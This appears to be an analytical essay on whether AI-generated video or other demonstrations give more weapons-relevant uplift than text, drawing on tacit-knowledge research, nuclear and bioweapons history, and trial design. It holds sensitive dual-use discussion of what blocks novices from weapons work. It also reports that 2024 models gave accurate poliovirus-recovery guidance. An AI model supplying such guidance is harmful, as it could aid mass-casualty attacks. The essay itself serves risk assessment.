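# Does demonstration-style media give more dangerous-capability uplift than text instructions?

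## What does it mean for a demonstration to give more uplift than text?

In discussions of AI risk, uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a given aid than without it. The worry is that an AI model might help an untrained person make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Most of that debate has been about models that answer in text, but models can now also produce speech, images and video. People tend to learn manual work by watching someone do it, so a model that can show a technique might be more dangerous than one that can only describe it.

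Whether a demonstration gives more uplift than text depends on what counts as a demonstration and on what else the person could have used. A direct test would randomly assign untrained people to receive either a demonstration or written instructions, then give them all a task relevant to weapons. No such trial appears in the public literature. The existing evidence is indirect and comes from related work, such as the sociology of skill and laboratory trials on harmless stand-in tasks.

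### Uplift and its baseline

Researchers do not agree on what uplift means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how several organisations use the term. RAND, a US policy research institute, counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) focuses on bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI seldom uses the word, and has applied it to changes between model versions, with no human in the comparison. The paper also notes that "uplift" presumes an improvement, although a trial may find no effect or a harmful one. For example, a confusing or mistaken video could leave a learner worse off than a good page of text.

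Uplift can also refer to different kinds of improvement. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, separates knowledge-based uplift (a better plan on paper) from "real uplift", where an untrained person becomes able to do the work. Demonstration matters mainly for real uplift.

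Uplift also depends on the baseline, meaning the resources people already have. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful uplift as the marginal increase beyond what conventional tools already allow, and they want the comparison group to have web search and the other resources people normally use. The internet already includes an enormous amount of instructional video, so text alone is seldom a realistic baseline for an AI-made demonstration.

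### Showing and seeing

Demonstration-style media here means material that shows an action being done: recorded or generated video, a sequence of pictures, an overlay on what the user sees, or a person or machine performing the action in the room. These are all output modalities, meaning forms in which a model answers. Input modalities are the forms in which a user can ask, such as typed text, speech or photographs.

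People often call a model "multimodal" without saying whether they mean its input or its output. A baker who photographs a collapsed loaf and gets a paragraph of advice has used image input, but the advice is still text. A clip of hands shaping dough is a demonstration, and a model could produce it from a typed question without any images of the baker's kitchen.

The Los Alamos team had problems with both format and content while designing their study. They first gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that took in and produced video, audio and text, thinking that untrained people might respond better to video and audio. Volunteers mostly found the interface distracting and went back to text. The model also kept generating instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. That error was in the content and would have been just as wrong in text, so it doesn't show whether demonstration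 works better or worse.

### What text leaves out

The case for demonstration rests on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people use but have not written down or cannot fully put into words. The idea goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." The standard example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist keeps balance through many small muscular adjustments, usually without knowing what they are. Polanyi's explanation is that the cyclist attends to the ride and relies on the adjustments, and would stop being able to ride if they turned their whole attention to the adjustments.

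Polanyi saw limits in both words and examples. Studies that break a skill into its movements may help in training, he wrote, but a learner who has mastered every movement must still discover the knack of combining them. A pupil who is shown an example must likewise work out by their own effort what it does not convey. In one of his anecdotes, however, film conveyed something that photographs did not, although the case involved recognition rather than manual skill. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only on seeing a film of him walking.

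In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins made the idea of tacit knowledge easier to apply by dividing it into three kinds. A recording would convey each kind to a different degree.

**Relational tacit knowledge** is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping a secret, or an expert does not realise what the novice needs to hear. A recording can carry this kind, sometimes without the expert knowing it. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critical essay on Collins's work, retells a good case from his study of laboratories building a new type of laser in the 1970s. As *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* recounts it, one lead in the device had to be short, and scientists who copied working designs got it right without knowing that it mattered. A clear film of a working laser could have passed that on too, provided the viewer copied faithfully. There is also some evidence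 from medicine. Henry, in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, describes filming doctor's appointments and then interviewing the doctors and patients about the footage. Most of their comments concerned things they had merely failed to notice at the time. (They had all been in the room, of course, which a novice watching a stranger's video has not.)

**Somatic tacit knowledge** lies in trained hands and senses. Collins argues that it too could in principle be made explicit, because science could one day describe everything the body does. But reading a description of a skill does not give anyone the skill. Polanyi published a formula for staying upright on a bicycle, and Collins grants that no human can ride by it, though a quick enough robot might. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins has confused the task with a person's knowledge of it, since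 the robot's success changes nothing for the human learner. The objection seems right here. A recording can show the order and pace of a skilled movement and what a good result looks like, but it can't convey how hard the hand is pressing, and the viewer still has to practice.

**Collective tacit knowledge** belongs to a community and depends on its shared judgements. In Collins's example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but somebody still has to judge when a loaf is too imperfect to accept, and that standard is social. He thinks this kind of knowledge cannot be made explicit "as far as we can foresee". A recording could show a baker rejecting ten loaves, but the viewer might still not judge the eleventh as a baker would, because people normally acquire such judgement by spending time among practitioners.

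Collins adds that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to the person who lacks them. So if novices do better after watching a video, their success alone isn't enough to tell which gap the video filled. The boundaries also shift over time, because a trick of the trade becomes part of everyone's baseline once somebody films and posts it. Revill and Jefferson argued in 2014 that information and communications technology had already partly eroded some of the tacit knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

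### Three comparisons that people run together

"Does video beat text?" can mean at least three things.

The purest comparison of a demonstration with text holds the content fixed and changes only the medium. This is hard because a film of someone at work includes details that no writer thought to mention, and those details may be the film's whole advantage. Researchers can defensibly add these details to the text or leave them out, but the two choices measure different things. Adding them makes the comparison fairer but removes some of what the researchers set out to measure, while leaving them out means comparing more information with less.

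Another version of the question compares generated video with the video already online, and this is the comparison that matters for what an AI model adds. A generated clip might match the learner's own equipment or show a step that nobody has filmed, but it might also be wrong. A large advantage of video over text doesn't show how much the model adds, because the novice could have watched existing videos without it.

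The last version compares one-way demonstration with guidance that responds to the learner. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) gives the clearest example. Physicists in Moscow had measured an unusually high quality factor in sapphire (roughly, how slowly a crystal stops ringing), and for twenty years nobody in the West could repeat the result. In 1998 a Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced the result. They succeeded after he returned in 1999 and worked with them for another week. The Glasgow team learned partly by watching him, above all how many patient repetitions the measurement took. He also watched them, changed their set-up and predicted which changes would make things worse. Collins argues that the expert does not know what the novice is missing and the novice does not know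 what to ask, and that watching each other work solves this problem. A recording lets the novice watch the expert, but the expert cannot watch the novice. This is a single case among professional physicists, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not show how much responsive guidance would help a beginner.

Responsiveness is also separate from the medium. A study that compares a text chatbot with a library of recorded videos changes both, because only the chatbot responds to the learner. Its results therefore can't show which of the two caused any difference in uplift.

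### A worked example

Suppose three groups of 100 novices try to fold a paper crane. The first group gets written instructions, the second can use existing videos, and the third gets video that a model generates for them.

| Aid | Successes out of 100 | Risk ratio against text | Risk ratio against existing videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 20 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Existing videos | 50 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
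| Generated video | 52 | 2.6 | 1.04 |

The risk ratio is the success rate in one group divided by the success rate in another. A developer could truthfully announce that generated video made people 2.6 times as likely to succeed as text did. But the ratio is only 1.04 when generated video is compared with the videos people already had. Those existing videos could have produced 30 of the 32 extra successes over text.

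Even those last two successes might be luck. With 100 people per group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between 50 and 52 runs from about 12 percentage points in favour of existing videos to about 16 points in favour of generated ones. A trial would need nearly 10,000 people in each group to detect a true two-point difference reliably.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose the ratio as the main measure of uplift because it has no units and so allows comparison across very different tasks. That is a real advantage, but the ratio misleads when the baseline success rate is high or zero. If half the baseline group succeeds, the ratio can't exceed 2, even if everyone with the aid succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect worth worrying about, but no aid could reach that if the baseline is above 20%. If nobody in the baseline group succeeds,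 the ratio is infinite as soon as one person in the other group does. They treat an infinite ratio as a warning that people have gained a new capability. Sometimes that will be true, but zero successes in 100 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, so a single success in the other group may be very weak evidence of a new capability.

Reporting the absolute difference, in percentage points, avoids some of this. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on difficult biology problems as novices with the internet alone. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with AI models, a difference of about 12 percentage points. (Dividing those rounded figures gives roughly 3.5; the study's own estimate has a confidence interval from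 2.63 to 6.87.) Despite the large relative gain, novices with AI models still got more than four-fifths of the problems wrong.

A small difference can still be harmful. Multiplying the difference by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes, which can't be calculated from the ratio alone. Where one success could kill many people, a difference of two percentage points may be too large.

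### The hypothesis and its rivals

The main hypothesis is that novices fail at dangerous technical work partly because text does not convey the physical skill, and that showing them would help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) suggests, after a laboratory trial run by the research group Active Site, that such skills "may be more effectively conveyed through demonstration". Even if video teaches well, AI adds danger in this way only if lacking the skill is what stops novices, the skill is visible, and existing videos do not already show it.

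Something else may be stopping them. The instructions may simply be wrong, in which case accurate text would beat a fluent but mistaken video.

Or novices may know what to do but lack practice. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people get good at biological work through repeated failure under a mentor, and that finding instructions is not the hard part. A reader who had worked with DNA replied that this was a slight exaggeration, and that basic coordination is enough for most of the work. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak take a view closer to the reader's in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, published by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio in October 2026. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, and that only skills such as diagnosing unfamiliar failures take years. The two essays disagree about how hard the skills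 are to learn, but both treat repetition as central to learning them. If both are right, a demonstration might spare a novice some, but not all, of the failed attempts.

Materials and equipment are a separate obstacle, and no medium supplies them. Organisation is another obstacle whenever several people need to combine their work, and it has repeatedly been one in weapons programmes.

These explanations can all be true at once, in which case their effects multiply. Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that a demonstration raises success at the manual part of a project from 20% to 52%, but only one person in twenty can do everything else the project requires. If the two are independent, overall success rises from 1% to 2.6%. The demonstration still makes success 2.6 times as likely, but the absolute gain shrinks from 32 percentage points to 1.6.

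## What do weapons programmes show about knowledge that documents do not carry?

The belief that text leaves out something vital to weapons work comes mostly from history and sociology. Researchers studied people who tried to repeat difficult technical work, often with good documents, and struggled until they spent time with someone who had already done it. None of these people learned from a recording and very few were novices, so the studies are only indirect evidence about demonstration-style media. The earliest study is about a benchtop laser.

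### Copying a laser

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique to Britain. The laser suited his study because it was easy to tell whether one worked.

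Several of the people he spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, and none had succeeded, even with unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded learned through visits and phone calls to a laboratory that already had a working laser, or by exchanging staff with it. Four of the twelve links he mapped involved somebody moving for a long period. Contact did not guarantee success, and people would visit, go home, fail and phone again. Twice, people tried to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

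This result is weaker evidence against text than it looks, because the articles lacked detail, partly on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that its articles gave enough information to prove the work had succeeded but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. Rival laboratories were similarly guarded with visitors, answering questions truthfully but volunteering nothing. Collins did find one unusually full article, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. When he wrote, an American university was trying to build a laser from it, and had begun by phoning its authors to check a detail. This was the fairest test of text in the study, but he had no result to report.

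Some of the gaps were accidental. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, and found the job impossible. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

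The laser's lead, which had to be short, is a similar case. In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains that people who had visited a working laser built a complicated metal frame to hold a heavy component close to the electrode. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put the component on the bench, which made the lead too long. A photograph might have prevented that mistake.

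Seeing a working laser was not always enough to build one, though. One British group built what seemed to them an exact copy of a laser that worked elsewhere, but it failed. They could not explain why and gave up. The laboratories that passed on the technique did not fully understand it themselves, so visitors could miss something crucial even if they examined the laser closely and nobody hid anything from them.

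### What a week together added

Collins's later study of the Glasgow physicists who needed help from Moscow to measure the quality of sapphire shows in more detail what people learn through contact. Collins lists several kinds of knowledge that pass between people who work together, besides the details that neither side thinks to raise. Experts conceal some tricks, and journals have no room to print others. People can convey some things only by pointing, demonstrating or feeling. Visitors also pick up habits without either person realising that they matter.

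The Moscow physicist's visits supplied examples of most of these. The Glasgow team had been pumping air out of their chamber for about two and a half hours before each measurement. The visitor halved the time, because a poorer vacuum was good enough for exploratory runs. He also hung the crystal on a much shorter thread, which meant fewer wasted set-ups. The thread needed a trace of grease, and one of his methods was to run it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists began using grease from behind their own ears, found that only some of them had suitable skin, and recorded in the laboratory notebook whose grease they had used. One of them, who judged the amount by the band it left on the crystal, told Collins, "There's a feel for what's enough and what's too much."

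The visits also gave the team a reason to persist. After only a few days in Moscow, they were convinced that the Russian results were genuine. They had not seen a high measurement there, but they were impressed by how carefully the Russians worked. They stayed confident through months of failure at home, including three weeks spent trying twenty ways of suspending a crystal that the Moscow physicist had left with them. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said. They still believed him, and in June 1999 they got their high measurement.

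A member of the team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, so the skill had been passed on. But contact with the Russians may not have been strictly necessary. Collins mentions that an Australian group briefly reported its own replication in July 1999, and that an American group had measured high values in glass by an entirely different method. He accepts that people can reinvent a technique or invent another that does the same job.

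### Could the bomb be forgotten?

The Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons will have been uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense" if design work stops and no new generation learns from the people who did it. The physics would survive in textbooks, but anyone who wanted to build the weapons again would have to repeat something like the original invention. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

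MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* gives the fullest account of the evidence, beginning with how badly the first physicists underestimated the job. An early plan for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, provided for eighteen scientists, twenty assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Many of the hardest problems turned out to be in engineering.

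MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed weapons designers, mostly between 1989 and 1991. The designers said that even their best computer models were approximations, and that they relied on a judgement that people acquired by working alongside experienced colleagues and seeing tests through. The remaining evidence is how long later countries took. MacKenzie gives these dates for the five best-documented programmes:

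| Programme | Started | First test | Significant contact with an earlier design team | Tried to copy an earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | No | No |

None of the later programmes was as quick as the first, although all of them knew that a bomb was possible and two set out to copy one. The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description from the spy Klaus Fuchs. Officials questioned why its leader needed the seventy people he asked for, but he ended up needing many times that number. The British team included people who had worked at Los Alamos, Fuchs among them, and they compiled a manual from memory in the hope of avoiding most of the American work, but this largely failed. They often did not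 know how to make the finished product, even though they knew what it should be like.

The Soviet and British rows are the closest this history comes to comparing documents with people. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, Dennis points out that Britain had access to Fuchs himself while the Soviet Union had his documents, and that both ran into trouble. If contact were worth far more than documents, Britain should have been faster, but it took five years and the Soviet Union took four. The two rows show no clear advantage for contact, though the comparison is poor because Stalin gave the work enormous priority, while Britain had fewer resources and parts of its government were reluctant to release skilled staff.

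Later cases also suggest that documents leave out some of the knowledge needed to build a weapon, though with complications similar to those in the early cases. American officials said that China had given Pakistan a complete design, but Pakistan still needed several years. One official reportedly compared the design to a recipe, which doesn't guarantee that a cook's first attempt will work. Iraq collected the open literature and bought a great deal of equipment, but it had no weapon by 1991, after about fifteen years. MacKenzie attributes much of this to a shortage of skilled people, but an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also pushed Iraq onto a harder route. In the United States, a second weapons laboratory at Livermore had access to Los Alamos's documents, and its first two tests still failed. Livermore was deliberately trying something new, however, so these were not failed attempts to copy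 an existing design.

MacKenzie acknowledges weaknesses in the argument. The years in the table include making the nuclear material, which usually took far more money and labour than designing the weapon, so nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. The designers also had a motive to stress judgement, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, although the minority who favoured a ban agreed with them about judgement. The first tests abroad all seem to have succeeded, which would be surprising if the work depended heavily on skills that only contact can pass on. The cases are also weak evidence about a group with modest aims. MacKenzie and Spinardi write in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research, that nothing they found rules out somebody assembling a crude device reasonably quickly by taking short cuts.

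Dennis's more modest conclusion seems about right. Lacking tacit knowledge probably won't stop a programme, but it will mean more early failures, higher costs and a longer wait. A government can often absorb these setbacks, but a small group may not be able to, in which case delay could amount to failure.

Dennis adds that the amount of tacit knowledge a task needs can fall over time. His example is the polymerase chain reaction, a standard way of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on a technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Now laboratories can buy a machine and train novices to use it, because manufacturers have built much of the skill into the equipment.

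### A bomb on paper

The Nth Country Experiment is the usual counterexample to the claim that weapons programmes depend on knowledge that documents do not carry. In the spring of 1964, the Livermore laboratory asked two young physicists with recent doctorates to design a nuclear weapon from public sources, to find out whether a country with limited resources could do the same. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original pair left the following year. According to newly declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2025), the laboratory strictly separated the physicists from its own expertise. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because the managers worried that "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" might give something away.

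The work took three years instead of the one the laboratory had planned. In April 1967 the design went through what the participants called a hypothetical test. One of them recalled that James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, later told them the design would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

This case is striking for a comparison of media because the participants succeeded with almost nothing but text and calculation. However, when somebody asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quartile of American physicists with doctorates. They also knew from the start that a bomb could be built, which the wartime scientists had not known.

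Most importantly, the Nth Country Experiment produced only a paper design. The participants' plans assumed that the imaginary country already had laboratories, factories and a workforce of several hundred. *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (Nuclear Secrecy Blog, 2012) calls designing a bomb on paper "nothing doing" compared with producing the material, making the parts and assembling them without getting killed. A paper design can't show whether workers could make the parts and notice faulty ones, or whether managers could coordinate the project. The assessment of the design was also only an expert's opinion. The designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed would have wanted a real test, although MacKenzie allows that their doubts may not apply to simpler weapons than the ones they worked on.

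The experiment and the national histories conflict less than they seem to. The national programmes had most of their trouble with manufacture, which the young physicists never attempted. The conflict is over whether design itself requires something like an apprenticeship. On that question, the experiment is evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi, at least for excellent physicists designing a first weapon. It doesn't show how a novice would do, with text or anything else.

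### Teams, secrecy and people who move

Biological programmes are closer to the current worry about AI, since much of the work happens at a laboratory bench. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the former American and Soviet programmes. She argues in a podcast interview about her book, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, that knowledge was the main barrier, because expertise from civilian biology did not transfer easily to weapons work.

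Her clearest example is a Soviet facility that opened in the 1970s with leading civilian virologists on its staff. They took about five years to learn the work, even with help from weapons scientists at another site. American veterans told her they had needed about two decades to feel they knew enough. She also says experience with one organism helps little with another, so a group that fails and switches organisms has to start learning again. By her count, only the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded in developing biological weapons, and even their success was limited.

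She retells a case from Kathleen Vogel's research that shows how hard it can be to move work between sites. Vogel studied a published virus experiment from the early 2000s that depended on one simple-looking laboratory task. A postdoctoral researcher from Belgium learned to do the task over about a year in the New York laboratory, but he couldn't reproduce his own work back in Belgium. The suggested explanation was a difference in local conditions that nobody had measured, and even the New York laboratory sometimes failed. The researcher had watched experts at length, practised beside them and done the task himself. If local conditions were the problem, a recording of his teachers would not have helped him in Belgium.

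Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that facilities also differed in who held the knowledge. At some it belonged mainly to individuals, and at others to teams in which no one member knew everything. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments funded former weapons scientists so that they would not take their skills abroad. She thought this sensible at the time, but later concluded that, where knowledge was communal, the policy had preserved dangerous expertise by keeping the teams together. A scientist who left such a team took only part of its knowledge, and a film of one person at work would presumably also miss much of it.

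Management can undo the advantage of having skilled people. People in a weapons programme have to talk to each other to create knowledge, share it with those who need it and use it. Covert programmes restrict this communication to avoid detection, dividing the work into compartments and limiting what each person may know, which makes them worse at learning.

One of her interviews suggests why experts can be poor judges of how much knowledge the work requires. She asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make a biological weapon, and he first said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the stages one at a time. At each stage he thought of something else they would have to know, and he concluded that perhaps it wasn't so simple. Former American scientists responded the same way. This fits the idea that experts forget how much they know, though people who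 are asked to look for difficulties will usually find some.

These findings rest on what people remembered years afterwards, with no comparison group. The five years and the two decades are how long large state organisations took to meet military ambitions, and a cruder effort might need less. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviewer suggested that a long chain of difficult steps makes success unlikely rather than impossible. She replied that it depends on who is trying, because a trained biologist would learn much faster than somebody with no background.

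### Aum Shinrikyo

The most frequently cited case outside government is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993. According to Olvera, the cult had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists, yet the attack harmed nobody. She concludes that its specialists lacked experience with the particular work they were attempting. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account of covert programmes suggests that secrecy may also keep an organisation from using the skills it has. In the Hear This Idea conversation, her interviewer adds that people willing to join an illegal project may not be the ones best able to carry it out.

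One failure can't distinguish between these explanations, and it may not be typical. A reader of Olvera's essay called the cult's biological effort "freakish incompetence" that might not recur, and pointed to a more methodical and more successful attack by another group in 1984. The cult whose biological effort failed also killed more than a dozen people with a chemical weapon in 1995, so it was not incompetent at everything. The case is even weaker as evidence about media, because no account of it establishes that the members had good written instructions and lacked only someone to show them what to do.

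### Which part of contact could a recording replace?

At best, these histories compare learning from documents with learning from people, so they don't establish that text fails and demonstration works. An expert who spends time with learners demonstrates the work, but also corrects them, supervises their practice and gives them a reason to keep going. Sometimes the expert brings materials too, as the Moscow physicist did when he arrived in Glasgow with his own silk thread and another piece of sapphire. Because the learners got all of this together, we can't tell from their success how they would have done with the demonstration alone.

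Whether film can transfer tacit knowledge depends partly on how people define the term. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition: knowledge that nobody has formulated explicitly and that "therefore" people cannot effectively store or transfer by entirely impersonal means. That "therefore" may not hold for video, because a camera can store a movement that nobody has ever put into words. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, avoid this problem by saying that people can gain tacit knowledge "only through social interaction". Film then can't transfer tacit knowledge, but only because anything a novice learned from a film wouldn't count as tacit. This definition doesn't settle the practical question of how much novices can learn from films.

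A sentence of text could have told the Glasgow team that a shorter pumping time was good enough for exploratory runs. Text could also have prepared them for the number of attempts they would need. Collins proposes that scientific papers state how many runs a result took at first and how many it still takes, so that readers know how long to persist. A film might convey this less well than a sentence, because its editor would probably cut the failures.

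Film would have been more useful for showing how short the thread was. The Moscow group had published a book with a diagram of a crystal hanging on a very short thread, but Collins notes that a reader could easily have taken the drawing as schematic. Footage of the real apparatus would have removed the doubt, but so would a photograph. Film would help only partly with greasing the thread. Viewers would remember seeing a physicist rub it on his nose, but they would still need practice to judge the right amount of grease, and their own skin might not produce a suitable kind.

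A recording can't correct a learner, because correction depends on somebody seeing what the learner has done. It is less clear whether a recording could build trust. Many Western physicists had doubted the Russians' published figures for years, and Collins remarks that the measurement would have been very easy to fake, so footage of a good result might not have persuaded them either. The Glasgow team came to believe the result after days in the same laboratory.

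The laser study could not have settled the matter, because visitors there seem not to have taken pictures home. Collins thought laboratories probably had an etiquette that let guests remember what they saw but not photograph it. By 2014, at least one journal required its authors to film their techniques, to narrow the gap between tacit and explicit knowledge, according to an editorial that discusses the sapphire case (Nature, 2014). The journal's existence shows that scientists expect film to help, but it does not show how many viewers can then do the work.

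The laser study's finding about go-betweens may be the most relevant to AI-generated video. People who had not built the laser themselves could not pass on the technique, however many of the details they had. A model that has learned a procedure only from written descriptions is in much the same position, and its video could leave out whatever the descriptions left out. A model trained on footage of people doing the work might do better.

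## Have untrained people succeeded from instructions alone?

At least one person with no scientific training has completed long and dangerous technical work without a teacher. He learned from the internet, but he repeatedly had to work out why things had gone wrong, so it's debatable whether he succeeded from instructions alone. Researchers disagree about what his case implies for biological weapons. If instructions are already enough for a determined novice, demonstrations can't make such work newly possible, but they might still help more people do it, or do it faster.

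### A bomb-maker who taught himself

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that the usual way of assessing AI models creates a false sense of security. In their view, assessors wrongly assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, and therefore underrate models that can only put things into words. In a June 2025 draft, they also criticize the standard tests for overlooking how much AI could help both people with some skill and people with none.

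Their main case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary on their paper, Breivik worked alone from the first idea to a working device and relied heavily on online sources. He kept notes, partly as a record and partly as a guide for others. The notes show that he couldn't simply follow written instructions. He had to choose between alternatives to suit his circumstances, and he kept running into unexpected problems.

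The case is good evidence that a novice can manage without an apprenticeship, but those problems make it much weaker evidence that he can manage without the skills an apprenticeship would have given him. Brent and McKelvey use the case to challenge the idea that dangerous technical work depends on tacit knowledge, but somebody who learns by trial and error to tell a good result from a bad one has acquired tacit knowledge without a teacher.

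A self-taught attacker is as dangerous as one who never needed teaching, but the distinction matters for predicting what a new aid would add. If Breivik succeeded because he practiced, clearer instructions or a film might have prevented some of his failures but probably wouldn't have replaced the practice. We also can't credit his success to text in particular, because online sources may include pictures and video.

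Brent and McKelvey also review past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses, and conclude that text can convey such tasks. They identify "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and performing procedures, and argue that a language model can describe these in words. To test this, they held conversations with three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judged that the models gave accurate guidance.

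The test consisted of conversations, though, and no untrained person then tried to follow the advice at a bench. It shows that models could already describe the procedure accurately in 2024, and later models are more capable, but it doesn't show that a novice could carry it out. It therefore doesn't address Collins's point that nobody learns to ride a bicycle from a description of riding one.

### Are explosives a fair comparison for biology?

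*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* reports that Brent and McKelvey assert that Breivik's work was easily more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses. If they are right, an untrained person who could do Breivik's work ought to be able to learn those manipulations. But complexity is only one of the things that make a task hard to learn alone.

Biology also involves living material. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out in the Hear This Idea interview that people need time to acquire weapons expertise in the nuclear field too, but that only biological weapons start from living organisms. These are unpredictable, and they react to their surroundings and to the way people handle them. Experienced researchers often judge how the work is going by cues that they struggle to describe. They may remark that their cells look happy, for example, without being able to explain what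 a happy cell looks like. (It is at least something they can see, so pictures might convey part of what words leave out.)

Olvera also notes that a trace of contamination is usually negligible in chemistry, whereas in biology the contaminant can multiply. Someone working in an improvised laboratory might have repeated cultures fail and not understand why for weeks, if ever.

This weakens the comparison on its most important point. Breivik succeeded by noticing and correcting his failures, which a person can do only if the failures are noticeable and their causes can be found. A beginner in biology often has less information about what failed and why.

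Not all the differences make biology harder, however. A mistake with explosives can kill the learner, while a beginner can usually throw away a failed culture and start again. Jia and colleagues add that many laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for a procedure) tolerate a fair amount of error.

I would not put much weight on the complexity claim either way, because the number of difficult operations is a poor guide to how well somebody could learn them without help. Breivik's case shows only that assessors shouldn't rule a person out for lacking formal training.

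### Weeks of practice or years of judgement

Jia and colleagues approach the problem by asking how long different skills take to learn. They complain that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything from handling a basic instrument to diagnosing a failure that nobody has seen before. Lumping these together makes a single barrier that looks higher than it is. They propose a spectrum instead:

| Skill | What it involves | Estimated time to learn |
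|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Separate movements with clear signs of success | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a workflow | Completing a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Spotting known problems whose fixes are documented | Weeks to months |
| Improving a protocol | Adjusting it to the equipment, scale, organism or laboratory | Months to years |
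| Diagnosing new failures | Finding the cause of a problem that no document covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement, at the bottom of the table, is a real barrier for novices. But they argue that a skill can be very hard to acquire and still not be needed to cause harm. They maintain that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that inexperience therefore offers little protection.

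As evidence that novices can acquire such skills, they cite the estimated 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022. About 7,500 students a year, some still at school, take part in iGEM, a competition in which teams engineer new biological systems. Amateurs work in community laboratories or build their own, and teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

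These examples show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but they are weaker evidence that people can learn it from instructions alone. Biology students get years of supervised practice, working equipment and help when something goes wrong, and iGEM teams have advisers. The teenagers working at home are the closest to the novices in question, but amateurs who write about their experiments are usually the ones who succeeded. We don't know how many others followed the same instructions and gave up.

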